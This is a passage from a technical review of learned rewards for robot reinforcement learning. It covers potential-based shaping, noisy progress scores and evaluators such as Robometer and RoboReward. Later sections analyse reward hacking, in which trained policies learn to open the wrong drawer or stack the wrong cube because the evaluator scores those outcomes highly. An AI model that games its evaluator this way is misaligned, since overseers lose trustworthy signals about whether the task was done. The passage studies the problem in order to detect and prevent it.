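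The reward for standing still depends on the threshold and on the scores the images get. The suggested threshold is 0.7, and the score is 0.7 times the image's similarity to the goal sentence minus 0.3 times its similarity to the first image. Unless the program rescales the score, getting near the threshold would require a nearly perfect match with the sentence and almost no resemblance to the first image. At a score of 0, the suggested settings give an activation of about 0.001, so both the repeated reward and the intended bonus for finishing would be tiny.

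In its main training experiment, *Reward-Zero* improved on a hand-written reward for a four-legged robot that had to reach a target position. Staying near the target does no harm in that task, so the result is weak evidence about tasks like opening a drawer.

### How large the score should be

Invariance holds at any scale, but the scale affects how well the agent learns. Suppose the drawer sensor gives 1 for success and the designer multiplies the score by 5. The state with the gripper beside the handle then has a potential of 1.4. Opening the drawer ends the episode at zero potential, so the successful step receives 1 − 1.4 = −0.4. A learner with accurate values for earlier states would still recognize success as the best outcome, but an untrained one would treat its first success as a punishment. Keeping the highest scaled score well below the goal reward avoids this.

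A score can also vary too little. One version of the *Event2Reward* model, trained only on comparisons between moments, satisfied more held-out comparisons than the other versions. But its predictions varied by only 0.002 over an average recording, and robots learned less from it than from the version that combined both kinds of training.

The score's zero point matters under the discounted difference, although it cancels under the plain difference. A robot that stands still earns −(1 − γ)Φ per step, which is a small penalty if the score Φ is positive and a small reward if it is negative. With γ = 0.99, a robot that idles at an embedding distance of 10 (Φ = −10) receives 0.1 per step. This makes no difference over the full return, but it can make idling look attractive early in training. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement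 Learning*, show that the benefit of shaping depends on the task reward and the learner's initial value estimates. Adding a suitable constant to the potential can increase that benefit.

### Does the plain difference make robots stall?

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, argue that rewarding the plain difference creates a "semantic trap", in which the robot reaches a state of high progress and stays there without finishing. They start from the discounted return over T steps and let T go to infinity, so the final term, γ^(T−1) Φ(s_T), vanishes. This leaves the identity that VIP used to defend the plain difference.

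The algebra is correct for endless episodes, but it doesn't imply that the robot will stall. Progress reaches its maximum of 1 when the task is done, so if the episode continues after success, a robot that maximises accumulated progress should finish quickly and keep the task done.

If the episode ends at success, the return must still include the final term, which is the reward for the finished state. With γ = 0.98, the value the team used on real robots, an arm that reaches progress 0.9 at step 10 and stalls there forever adds 0.75 to the return from then on. Finishing at step 20 instead adds 0.82 with the final term but only 0.14 without it, so dropping the term makes stalling look better than finishing.

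The arm can get trapped short of the goal when finishing is risky. Suppose the last move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the arm stuck at 0.3. Ignoring the delay, trying is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, less than the 0.90 for staying put. A temporary dip in the score can have the same effect, as in the earlier example of a gripper that hides the handle. With the discounted difference added to a task reward, the arm should attempt the last move, because staying put earns no task reward. The discounted difference also subtracts (1 − γ) × 0.9 = 0.018 for each step the arm waits, and over an endless wait the discounted penalties add up to exactly the 0.9 it had gained.

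Tan and colleagues tested the choice on three real tasks. The full method reached 85.0% success, compared with 41.3% for a version without what they call policy-invariant shaping. They report that without this shaping, the robot stopped once it reached a state that was good enough.

The cause of this large drop is uncertain because we can't tell from the description whether the weaker version kept the separate reward of 1 for success. If it did, the robot in the example above would have received 1.50 for finishing and 0.75 for stalling, so the missing γ is unlikely to have caused the drop. Otherwise, the robot lost its success signal along with the γ.

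The comparison with a success-only reward is easier to interpret.

| | Success, 10 simulated tasks | Attempts needed | Success, 8 real tasks | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating 50 demonstrations | 31.5% | – | 9.8% | – |
| Success reward only | 79.9% | 560 | 68.0% | 183 |
| Full method | 81.0% | 395 | 95.2% | 150 |

"Attempts needed" counts the attempts before a robot reached 80% of its own final success rate. In simulation, the added reward sped up learning and barely changed the final success rate, as one would hope of a reward that does not change the goal. On real robots, it both sped up learning and raised the final success rate, perhaps because the robots trained without it had not yet reached their best policy.

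### Progress predicted from pairs of images

*Robo-Dopamine*'s evaluator predicts how far a task has progressed between a "before" and an "after" set of images from several cameras, rather than scoring single images. It also receives views of the start and the goal. The team trained it on 35 million before-and-after comparisons from about 3,400 hours of video of robots and people.

The prediction expresses a gain as a percentage of the distance still to go, and a loss as a percentage of the distance already covered. Moving from progress 0.5 to 0.6 is a gain of 0.1 out of 0.5, or 20%. Moving back to 0.5 is a loss of 0.1 out of 0.6, or about 17%. Using these percentages directly as rewards would therefore give the robot a net gain of about 3 points for every round trip, even with perfect predictions.

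Tan and colleagues first convert the predictions into a running estimate. A 20% gain from 0.5 gives 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the loss on the retreat brings it back to 0.5. The estimate also stays between 0 and 1. But it returns to its starting point only if the two predictions agree, which a pairwise model doesn't guarantee. If the model predicts a 10% loss for the retreat, the estimate is 0.54 after one round trip. Repeating the trip moves it towards 0.64, although the arm ends each trip where it began.

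To limit this drift, the team averages the running estimate with two others, which compare the current view directly with the start and with the goal. On the three real tasks, the average gave 85.0% success, compared with 70.0% for the running estimate alone and 65.7% and 62.5% for the two direct comparisons when each was used alone.

Drift alone doesn't break the theorem. The program keeps one progress number per moment, so the discounted differences still cancel even when the numbers are wrong. The proof in *Robo-Dopamine* also assumes that the episode never ends, and its formula doesn't set the potential to zero at success. An episode that does end can therefore leave partial credit, as in *AtomicRL*.

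The larger weakness is that both parts of the reward come from the same evaluator. To let robots train without a person watching, Tan and colleagues give the success reward of 1 whenever the estimated progress reaches 0.95. The theorem guarantees that the added differences won't change the best policy for this success reward, even when the evaluator is wrong. Without a sensor or a person to confirm success, a failed attempt that reaches 0.95 still earns the reward, and the best policy may be to repeat that failure. The team offers an optional consistency check against such errors.

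## How noisy scores affect each form

The damage from a wrong score depends on the form of the reward and on whether the error varies between readings or is fixed for a given state.

### Errors that change with every reading

Suppose each reading is the true score plus a random error with mean zero and variance σ², independent of the other errors. A raw reward contains one such error. The plain difference subtracts one reading from another, so it contains two, and their variances add to 2σ².

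Taking the difference also removes most of the signal. If the arm's approach raises the drawer score evenly from 0.20 to 0.28 over ten steps, each step adds 0.008. With σ = 0.01, the error in each difference has a standard deviation of 0.014. If the errors are normally distributed, about 29% of these correct steps earn a negative reward.

Most errors cancel in the sum of difference-form rewards. If one reading is 0.02 too high, the reward for the step that enters that state is 0.02 too high and the reward for the next step is 0.02 too low. Over an undiscounted episode, only the errors in the first and last readings remain, so the total has variance 2σ² however long the episode lasts. This holds only if the program uses the same reading for both steps. Otherwise, the total after 100 steps has a standard deviation of 0.14, which is more than the 0.10 that the arm earns for opening the drawer.

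Under raw similarity, the errors add up to a variance of Tσ² over T steps, so with σ = 0.01 the total has a standard deviation of 0.10 after 100 steps. But the signal grows faster than the noise. An arm that raises its score by 0.008 and stays there for 100 steps gains 0.8 in raw reward, eight times the noise. The same improvement adds only 0.008 to the undiscounted plain-difference total, about half the noise, because that total depends on just two readings instead of averaging many. With discounting, the plain difference behaves much like a raw reward, by VIP's identity, so it also averages the later readings.

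Errors of this kind don't change the expected return under either form, so the best policy stays the same, but the robot needs more attempts to find it.

Rounding causes the opposite problem, because a coarse score may not change at all. *Large Reward Models* includes a progress model with 11 possible outputs, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. *ARS* (2026) found that this model's progress score did not change over 76.7% of the short stretches of robot video in its test. Another model, R²VLM, often repeated an early estimate and gave zero change on 79.5% of the stretches. When *ARS* used the changes to choose training data, selection with these two models kept only about 14% of the stretches and led to the lowest success rates in the comparison, 38.6% and 41.5%. A raw reward would still have been positive where the difference was zero, but it could not have shown which movements helped.

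### Errors that stay with a state

Suppose a shadow raises the score of one arm position by 0.05 on every visit. Averaging more readings doesn't remove this error. Under raw similarity, an arm that stays in that position for 50 steps collects 2.5 in undeserved reward.

With the undiscounted plain difference, the arm gains 0.05 when it enters the position and loses 0.05 when it leaves. If future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, a loss 50 steps after entry counts as 0.03 at entry, so the arm has a net gain of 0.02. The discounted difference removes this gain because it also subtracts a small amount for every step the arm waits.

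If the episode ends with the arm in the shadow, the arm keeps the 0.05, which could be enough to make that position the best one, like the useless pose in the drawer example.

### When only increases count

If the program sets negative changes to zero, noise alone earns reward, even for a robot that does not move.

The change between two readings of a motionless scene has mean zero and a standard deviation of √2σ. If the errors are normal, the average after removing the negative values is

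√2σ / √(2π) = σ / √π ≈ 0.56σ

With clipping and σ = 0.01, a motionless arm earns about 0.0056 per step, or 0.56 over 100 steps. The true progress from the closed drawer to the open one is only 0.10. An arm that opens the drawer at step 20 earns about 0.20, including noise, because the episode then ends. Clipping therefore restores the reward for lingering that the difference form was supposed to remove.

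A threshold reduces the problem. If the program ignores rises smaller than 0.042 (three standard deviations of the noise), the motionless arm earns less than 0.01 over 100 steps. But the program will then usually miss the 0.02 rise when the drawer opens.

Rewarding only new record scores works better. If the reward equals the size of the improvement, a motionless arm receives 0.025 over 100 steps instead of 0.56, because the highest of 101 noisy readings of the same scene is on average about 2.5σ above the true score. If each new record instead brings a fixed reward of 1, the motionless arm receives about 4.

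*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates progress by comparing the robot's last five camera frames with short clips from one successful demonstration. The position of the best-matching clip gives the estimate, from 0 at the start of the demonstration to 1 at the end. The robot receives a reward of 1 if this estimate exceeds its previous maximum and the match is strong enough. Otherwise, the reward is zero and the old estimate stays in place. The team chose this design because the raw match scores jittered from step to step, and because failed attempts tended to produce weak matches rather than backward progress.

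In one pair of cloth-folding recordings, the failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one. Without the confidence test, it earned 1.89 times as much. When the team applied the same record rule to other evaluators, it earned 82% to 97% as much as the successful one. One pair of recordings can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a record rule alone doesn't remove false progress.

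RARM also outperformed a raw similarity reward on nine simulated tasks, where every method also had a success signal. This is weak evidence about raw rewards in general, because the raw version rewarded the best match with any part of the demonstration. A robot that has not moved matches the opening clip very well, so this reward does little to encourage progress. A closer comparison would have used the estimated progress itself as the reward at every step.

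### Learning from a language model's rankings

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, compared the score and its plain difference more directly. They gave a language model text descriptions of two consecutive states and asked which was closer to the goal. They then trained a small network to give each state a score that fits these answers. In their model, the probability of preferring state b to state a is

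1 / (1 + exp(−[Φ(b) − Φ(a)]))

One agent received the score as its reward, rescaled to mean zero and standard deviation 1. Another received Φ(s') − Φ(s). Lin and colleagues call the second reward potential-based, but it omits the discount factor and isn't added to a task reward, so the invariance theorem doesn't apply to it.

Their own theorem concerns inconsistent answers. Suppose the language model is asked about the same pair many times and prefers b in a fraction q of its answers. The training loss for this pair is lowest when the score difference is log(q / (1 − q)), which is 2.2 for q = 0.9, 0.4 for q = 0.6 and zero for q = 0.5. As the answers approach an even split, the plain difference between the two scores shrinks to zero. Under the raw form, the agent still receives whatever score level the two states share.

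This protects the agent from inconsistent answers, but not from a mistake the language model repeats. If the model picks the wrong state ten times out of ten, training gives that state a much higher score, and the difference form gives a large reward for moving there.

The main tests used a grid world in which an agent has to reach a green square with zero, one or two locked doors in the way. The agent has to find a key before it can open each door. The table gives the accuracy of the language models' rankings, followed by the accuracy of the score networks trained on those rankings.

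| Locked doors | Llama-3 8B | Mixtral | Llama-3 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% → 77% | 76% → 89% | 93% → 98% | 100% → 100% |
| One | 54% → 55% | 65% → 74% | 89% → 97% | 98% → 98% |
| Two | 58% → 66% | 60% → 66% | 90% → 96% | 99% → 99% |

The networks were usually more accurate than the rankings, probably because they combine answers about similar states. With Llama-3 70B or GPT-4, agents trained on the difference form learned fastest and reached the highest return. With the two weaker models, both forms failed whenever there was a locked door, so taking differences did not make up for poor scores.

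Collecting several answers for each pair made noisy rankings more useful. Lin and colleagues simulated noisy rankings for the two-door task by flipping correct answers at random. At 60% accuracy, an agent with the difference reward got no return when each pair had one answer, but came close to the best possible return when each had ten. With ten independent answers at that accuracy, the majority is right for 63% of pairs and wrong for 17%. The other 20% are ties, which push the scores together. Real errors are less independent, since a language model can make the same mistake about a situation every time. Still, asking Mixtral five times gave better results than asking once in all four environments they tested.

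The team also tested three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole, reaching with an arm, and Hopper, in which a one-legged robot must move forward without falling. The two forms mostly performed about equally, but the difference form did clearly better on the reaching task. On Hopper, the direct score did better with Mixtral and Llama-3 8B. The team had prompted the models to compare the robot's speed in two states, and Lin and colleagues suspect this led the weaker models to encourage it to keep accelerating.

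Unlike the drawer task, Hopper also has no finished state. A robot that hops at a good steady speed is doing the task, and a score based on speed rewards it at every step, while the difference form gives no reward. But the difference form did slightly better on Hopper with the two stronger models, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Both forms needed a penalty to prevent reward hacking. In every environment except the reaching task, which had a penalty on motor effort, Lin and colleagues subtracted a constant from the reward at each step. The difference form may need this penalty because of the leftover reward for waiting that Tan and colleagues described. In the one-door task, the agent learned from the difference form with a wide range of penalties, but many of the same values prevented any learning from the direct score.

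In the drawer example, no constant step penalty makes opening the drawer the best option under raw similarity if the arm can end the episode by crashing on its first step. The penalty must exceed 0.28 for opening the drawer at step 20 to score higher than hovering until step 100, but above about 0.25, crashing scores higher than opening. With the plain difference, opening scores highest of the three with no penalty or with any penalty below about 0.005.

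### Wrong labels with a task reward present

In June 2026, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* applied a similar idea to images and added a true task reward. Its method, VLM-PBRS, works in a loop:

1. A simulated robot explores without help while the program stores camera images.
2. The program picks two stored images at random and gives them to a vision-language model with a sentence describing the goal. The model describes the differences and outputs which image is closer to the goal, or that it has no preference.
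3. A network learns a score from these labels, in the same way as in Lin and colleagues' method.
4. The potential is 0.9 times the score after a function has squeezed it between 0 and 1. Terminal states get zero.
5. The robot learns from the task reward plus the discounted difference of the potential. The program recomputes the stored rewards whenever the score network changes.

The vision-language models had 16 billion parameters for the Meta-World tasks and 8 billion for FrankaKitchen, small enough to run on a single graphics card. The robot's policy received the exact positions of the arm and the objects instead of images, so the experiment tested only the effect of noisy images on the reward.

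Müller and Kudenko mainly compared their method, VLM-PBRS, with RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method that also learns a score from a model's choices between images but gives the robot the score itself as a reward. They added the task reward to RL-VLM-F as well, so the biggest remaining difference is whether the learned reward is raw or difference-form. This makes it one of the cleaner comparisons in the literature.

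They also measured the accuracy of the labels by taking 100 images per task from successful attempts and asking about every pair in both orders. A labeler that always chose the same position would be right 49.5% of the time.

| Task | Correct labels | RL-VLM-F compared with VLM-PBRS |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | About as good |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | Worse |
| Switch on a light | 60.4% | Worse |
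| Press a button | 59.4% | Worse |
| Open a window | 54.7% | About as good |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Worse |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Worse |

On the first five tasks, a robot trained with VLM-PBRS learned clearly faster than one trained with the task reward alone. On the door and drawer tasks, where the labels were no better than chance, it learned only slightly faster, and RL-VLM-F could do worse than the task reward alone. On the button task, a robot trained with VLM-PBRS learned faster than one trained with a hand-written reward. Each result is an average of five training runs.

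Overall label accuracy did not predict when the raw reward would do harm. The raw reward interfered with learning for the burner, where 70% of the labels were correct, but worked well for the window, where 55% were correct. Which states are mislabeled probably matters more than how many are.

The errors behind the window result make it less surprising. The vision-language model chose the second image in 94% of window comparisons, whatever the images showed. Because the program shows pairs in random order, this bias favours each image about equally often and brings their scores closer together. The few choices that depended on the images could still move the score in the right direction.

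In a harsher test, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model's labels with correct ones, then flipped a set share of them. They trained 20 robots on the door task at each level of accuracy. At 60% accuracy and above, the added reward sped up learning. Below 50%, robots tended to learn more slowly at first than with the task reward alone, because the added reward discouraged them from approaching the goal. They still learned the task, even when every label was wrong.

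The size of the task reward helps explain this. The robot receives 1 for every step of a 500-step episode on which the door is open. With a discount of 0.99, keeping the door open yields almost 100 in total, while the misleading potential never exceeds 0.9. Once the robot has opened the door by chance, the task reward far outweighs the potential. If the program instead gave a score of up to 0.9 at every step, a mistake could be rewarded nearly as much as success.

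All of this depends on the true task reward, which the simulator provided. A robot that learned only from the plain difference, as in Lin and colleagues' method, would learn to move away from the goal if every label were wrong.

### False positives and false negatives

The flipped labels were random, but the same kind of error often recurs in similarity scores. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied these errors in agents that follow written instructions in three games: Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft; Montezuma's Revenge, an old adventure game; and Minigrid, a set of navigation puzzles. The agents received a reward when their recent behaviour matched the current instruction, as measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

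Researchers altered correct pairs of behaviour and instruction by playing the behaviour backwards, adding "do not" to the instruction, swapping the order of two subtasks or removing one of them. The altered pairs still got high scores. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine could therefore earn much of the reward just for picking up the tool. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards even while falling off cliffs.

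These rewards hurt the agents more than they helped. The table gives each agent's score in the three games. DEIR rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states and uses no language model. Pixl2R and ELLM- are similarity rewards.

| Added reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
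| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Huang and colleagues argue that false positives, which reward incorrect behaviour, hurt more than false negatives, which leave correct behaviour unrewarded. A false negative leaves the agent where it would have been without the extra reward. A false positive gives it a reason to go somewhere useless, and it must later undo or repeat the work. Their formal argument treats the score as an estimate of future reward. Underestimates preserve an existing limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one, while overestimates can raise that limit. A higher limit doesn't prove that the policy will be worse, so the claim also needs experimental support.

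In one experiment, one agent missed a share of the rewards for completing subgoals. Another received all of these rewards, plus a one-time reward of 0.1 at each of several useless places. The second agent's results fell further. Since each useless place gave its reward only once, the harm did not depend on the agent staying there to collect more. However, the experiment used the same percentage for missing subgoal rewards and for places on the map with false rewards. The map has far more places than subgoals, so there were more false rewards than missing ones. The experiment therefore shows that small false rewards can do serious harm, but not that one false positive is worse than one false negative.

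The agent in this experiment also kept its false rewards after leaving the states that produced them. A difference-form reward would have subtracted them when the agent left, but the experiment did not include one.

BiMI, the team's remedy, pays at most once per instruction:

r = max(1[similarity ≥ threshold] − f, 0)

The bracket is 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The frequency f is the share of steps in the previous round of training on which this instruction passed the threshold. If an instruction appears fulfilled on 30% of steps, fulfilling it earns 0.7. The threshold is set using correct examples so that a chosen share of them, such as 90%, pass. This limits false negatives but doesn't guarantee a limit on false positives, because the set contains no incorrect examples.

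BiMI tripled Pixl2R's score in Minigrid. Most of that gain came from giving a single reward above a similarity threshold, which scored 31.2 without the frequency correction. Combining BiMI with DEIR gave a much better result than DEIR alone in Montezuma's Revenge and a slightly better one in Minigrid. Making rewards rarer reduced the damage from bad similarity scores, but in Crafter every version with a similarity reward still scored well below the agent with no added reward.

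### Do current models notice lost progress?

When a robot loses progress, a difference-form reward cancels the earlier reward for that progress only if the score falls. If a cup slips from the gripper and the score stays at 0.6 instead of dropping to 0.2, the difference form misses one penalty of 0.4, while the raw form gives 0.4 too much reward on every step until the robot recovers.

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem. The benchmark contains 3,156 recordings of a real robot turning over parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. Annotators marked the stages of each task and the frames that show a mistake, such as a dropped bottle. The robot makes at least one mistake in 263 recordings, and in all of them it recovers and finishes the task.

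REMORA is a new progress model that has a memory of earlier images and gives a probability to each of 201 levels of progress. If the probability peaks at several levels, the program picks the one closest to its last estimate. On the bottle task, REMORA's average error was 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.035 for an earlier model, SARM. SARM was slightly better at putting the moments of a recording in the right order.

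REMORA's main advantage was a steadier score. Its jitter, measured as the average size of y(t + 1) − 2y(t) + y(t − 1), where y is the estimate for a frame, was 0.0057, compared with 0.0166 for SARM. If SARM's jitter came entirely from independent normal errors, their standard deviation would be about 0.0085. The bottle task takes about 580 frames, so true progress averages 0.0017 per frame, while the noise in the difference between neighbouring frames would be about 0.012, seven times as large. Between frames one second apart, true progress would average 0.05 and the noise would still be 0.012. A designer who uses the change in such a score as a reward should therefore not compare neighbouring frames.

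Independent errors of that size would produce an average error of about 0.007, far below SARM's 0.035. Most of SARM's error must therefore change slowly, and a longer gap between frames doesn't remove it.

These averages provide little evidence about mistakes, because only 1 of the 196 parcel test recordings and 25 of the 120 bottle test recordings contain one. The target values used as correct answers are also approximate, because during a mistake they fall no faster than they rose before it, even if the robot drops the bottle instantly.

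Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested lost progress more directly. They collected 1,117 videos of robots attempting 52 tasks, including natural failures, and labelled when the robot completed each part of a task and when it lost that progress. They checked whether the scores from 27 evaluators moved in the right direction from one second to the next. Progress rose in about 90% of the changes they scored, so if an evaluator reported falls at random, about 10% of them would be real.

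| Evaluator | Rises detected | Falls detected | Reported falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 87% | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward (4B) | 26% | 4% | 21% |
| Robo-Dopamine (3B) | 41% | 40% | 14% |
| TOPReward | 56% | 50% | 11% |
| VLAC-Cut | 92% | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, two images at a time | 92% | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 60% | 24% | 74% |

No evaluator reliably detected when task progress fell. TOPReward caught half of the falls, but its reports were hardly better than chance. GPT-6.1 Sol raised few false alarms when it received the whole video, but missed three quarters of the falls. The typical model built for robotics reported a fall a quarter of the time when the task was advancing. Used as a difference-form reward, such a model would penalise a quarter of the robot's useful moves.

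General-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol noticed dropped objects much more often than misplaced ones. Putting a cup on the wrong shelf looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the instruction. Even the models built for robotics caught at most half of these placement errors.

Training on real mistakes helps somewhat. On 46 recordings in which a simulated robot lost progress and did not recover, the *Event2Reward* model trained only on elapsed time ranked the relevant moments correctly in 42% of cases. The version also trained on marked setbacks ranked them correctly in 54%.

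The evaluators were better at comparing finished attempts. For GPT-6.1 Sol and two others, the attempt with the highest final score was the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. The total of the undiscounted plain difference depends only on the first and last scores, so it can be fairly accurate even when many of the individual rewards that the robot learns from have the wrong sign.

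## When the robot learns to fool the evaluator

Noise adds random errors to the evaluator's scores. A robot that tries many behaviours during training and keeps the highest-scoring ones therefore drifts towards states where the score is too high.

Suppose the arm can hold many useless poses, each with a true score of 0.25, and the evaluator adds a fixed error to each pose's score. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score among ten poses is about 0.28 on average, which is below the open drawer's 0.30. Among a thousand poses, it is about 0.31. The evaluator is equally accurate in both cases, but the longer search finds a larger error. This may be why some encoders in VIP's experiments gave worse results when the planner tried more sequences.

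Rewarding the change in score does not help if the robot is still in the false-positive state when the episode ends. Attempts from the same starting scene all have the same starting score subtracted, so the undiscounted plain difference ranks final states in the same order as the evaluator's scores.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues measured this kind of exploit in October 2026. In their drawer task, the upper drawer is already partly open when the arm receives the instruction "open the middle drawer". The simulator classifies each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or an "other failure". In a wrong-object failure, the middle drawer opens less than the 54 mm needed for success, but the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further.

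The arm starts with a diffusion policy, a network trained on demonstrations to turn random noise into short sequences of movements. Each training run then lasts 40 rounds of 126 attempts, and the arm receives one reward per attempt. In the main experiment, that reward is the probability of task success that Robometer estimates from eight video frames. All attempts start from the same cabinet layout, so subtracting the first frame's score would barely change the ranking of outcomes.

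Before this training, the arm succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Each figure is uncertain by three to five points, so the last one is compatible with no change. The control had the same starting policy, learning algorithm and number of attempts, which leaves the learned reward as the cause of the extra wrong-object failures. Someone who watched only the success rate would have thought training with Robometer was going well.

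In a second study, Luo and colleagues started from a policy that earlier work had trained with learned rewards. They compared 2,560 attempts before and after training with Robometer, using the same random seeds. Of the attempts classed as "other failures" before this training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. The arm got better at opening drawers, but not much better at choosing the right one.

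The problem also appeared when a real Franka arm ran the simulation-trained policies, with 120 trials per condition. The wrong-object rate was 8.3% for the starting policy, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training on true completion. The 14.2-point gap between the two trained groups has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. Success rates, in the same order, were 10.8%, 17.5% and 20.0%, and the difference between the last two could easily be due to chance.

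### Accurate on average

Robometer passes a common test of accuracy on this task, scoring a random success from the starting policy above a random failure 85% of the time. But when the failure is a wrong-object failure, the figure is 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure is higher because 352 of the 424 failures are "other failures", which usually make little progress and are easy to recognise.

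Luo and colleagues then scored the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the average score fell to 0.02 or less for every outcome. With "open the top drawer", the average score rose from 0.68 to 0.75 for attempts that opened the middle drawer and stayed near 0.6 for those that opened the top one. Robometer's score therefore depends on the kind of task, but hardly at all on which drawer the instruction names.

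RoboReward has the same weakness, although its training data was meant to prevent it. Lee and colleagues paired videos of successful robots with altered instructions. For example, a video of a pepper going into a pot might come with an instruction to put it on a shelf. On 2,831 test examples checked by people, RoboReward-8B's scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, were off by 0.67 on average, the smallest error among 22 models. But on the drawer task, it gave attempts that failed by using the wrong object an average of about 4.8, the same as successes. When the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 4.91 and those that opened the top one averaged 4.83.

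Average accuracy still matters. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the robots trained with it. They also trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with 20 test trials for each result.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
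| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model with extra training for robotics, had an average error of 0.91. These results show that a more accurate evaluator can be much more useful, but the average error is a poor guide to any particular mistake that training might amplify.

### Which failures grow

Luo and colleagues explain their results with a standard formula. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, the best new policy gives each execution the probability

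new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means one then rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β acts as a temperature, and a lower β means stronger optimisation.

For example, suppose successes score 0.60, wrong-object failures 0.55 and other failures 0.15. These scores are invented, but the starting shares are close to those in the drawer task.

| Outcome | Score | Start | β = 0.25 | β = 0.125 | β = 0.05 |
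|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.60 | 17% | 43% | 60% | 77% |
| Wrong object | 0.55 | 14% | 29% | 33% | 23% |
| Other failure | 0.15 | 69% | 29% | 7% | 0% |

At β = 0.25, the share of wrong-object failures has doubled even though successes score higher. An outcome's share grows as long as its score exceeds the current average, which starts at 0.28, so wrong-object failures begin to shrink only once the average passes their score of 0.55. Subtracting a starting score of 0.20 from every reward would leave the shares unchanged, because it would multiply every weight by the same factor, exp(−0.20/β), which cancels when the weights are rescaled.

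If the first two scores are swapped, so that the wrong object scores 0.60, success rises from 17% to 35% at β = 0.25. It then falls to 31% at β = 0.05 and 9% at β = 0.02, a decline that the early rise does not predict.

Luo and colleagues saw such a fall in a smaller experiment, where the policy chose among only 24 fixed noise sequences and could settle on the highest-scoring ones. Over five runs with Robometer on the drawer task, success fell from 19% to 7% and wrong-object failures rose from 18% to 83%.

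Comparing an outcome's score with the average is right only if that outcome can replace any other. In the stacking task, the arm has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so favouring one position meant giving up the other. Wrong stacks therefore compete mainly with right stacks, and should become more common only if they score higher.

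Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position. With a nearly red decoy there, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and right ones 0.55, so Luo and colleagues predicted before training that wrong stacks would increase. They rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. With the cubes swapped, wrong stacks averaged 0.52, still above the overall average of 0.34 but below the 0.73 for right stacks. Training eliminated them, as predicted. A third arrangement, which mixed nearly red and blue decoys, also ended with no wrong stacks. Training on true success eliminated wrong stacks in all three arrangements.

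Designers can use the rule to check an evaluator before training. They run the starting policy a few hundred times, far fewer than the 5,040 attempts in a training run, then label the outcomes and compare the evaluator's average scores for competing outcomes. The check was right in all nine main studies, and in seven of them the prediction came before training. However, these studies cover only two tasks, and designers have to name the failure in advance. The check also can't test an exploit that the starting policy never produces.

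### The same test with LIV

LIV's similarity score also led to wrong-object failures, but only in some settings. In the smaller experiment with 24 noise sequences, Luo and colleagues rewarded each attempt once, using LIV's score for its last frame. The table combines four stacking runs, tested with a blue decoy.

| | Right cube | Wrong cube |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32% | 28% |
| Trained with LIV | 6% | 69% |
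| Trained on true success | 88% | 7% |

The policies trained on true success had a lower average LIV score than the untrained ones. The averages ranged only from about −0.18 for the competent policies to −0.16 for those trained with LIV. Success collapsed while the cosine rose by less than 0.01.

With a nearly red decoy, the same LIV-trained policies showed no clear increase in wrong stacks. On the drawer task, none of six runs with LIV clearly increased either wrong-object failures or success. The score was apparently too poor a training signal for the arm to learn to open either drawer.

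### Putting the other objects back

The exploit works because the evaluator rewards moving the wrong object. Luo and colleagues removed that reward without retraining Robometer. After each attempt, their program restores the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, moves every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, and renders the frames again. Robometer then scores the edited video.

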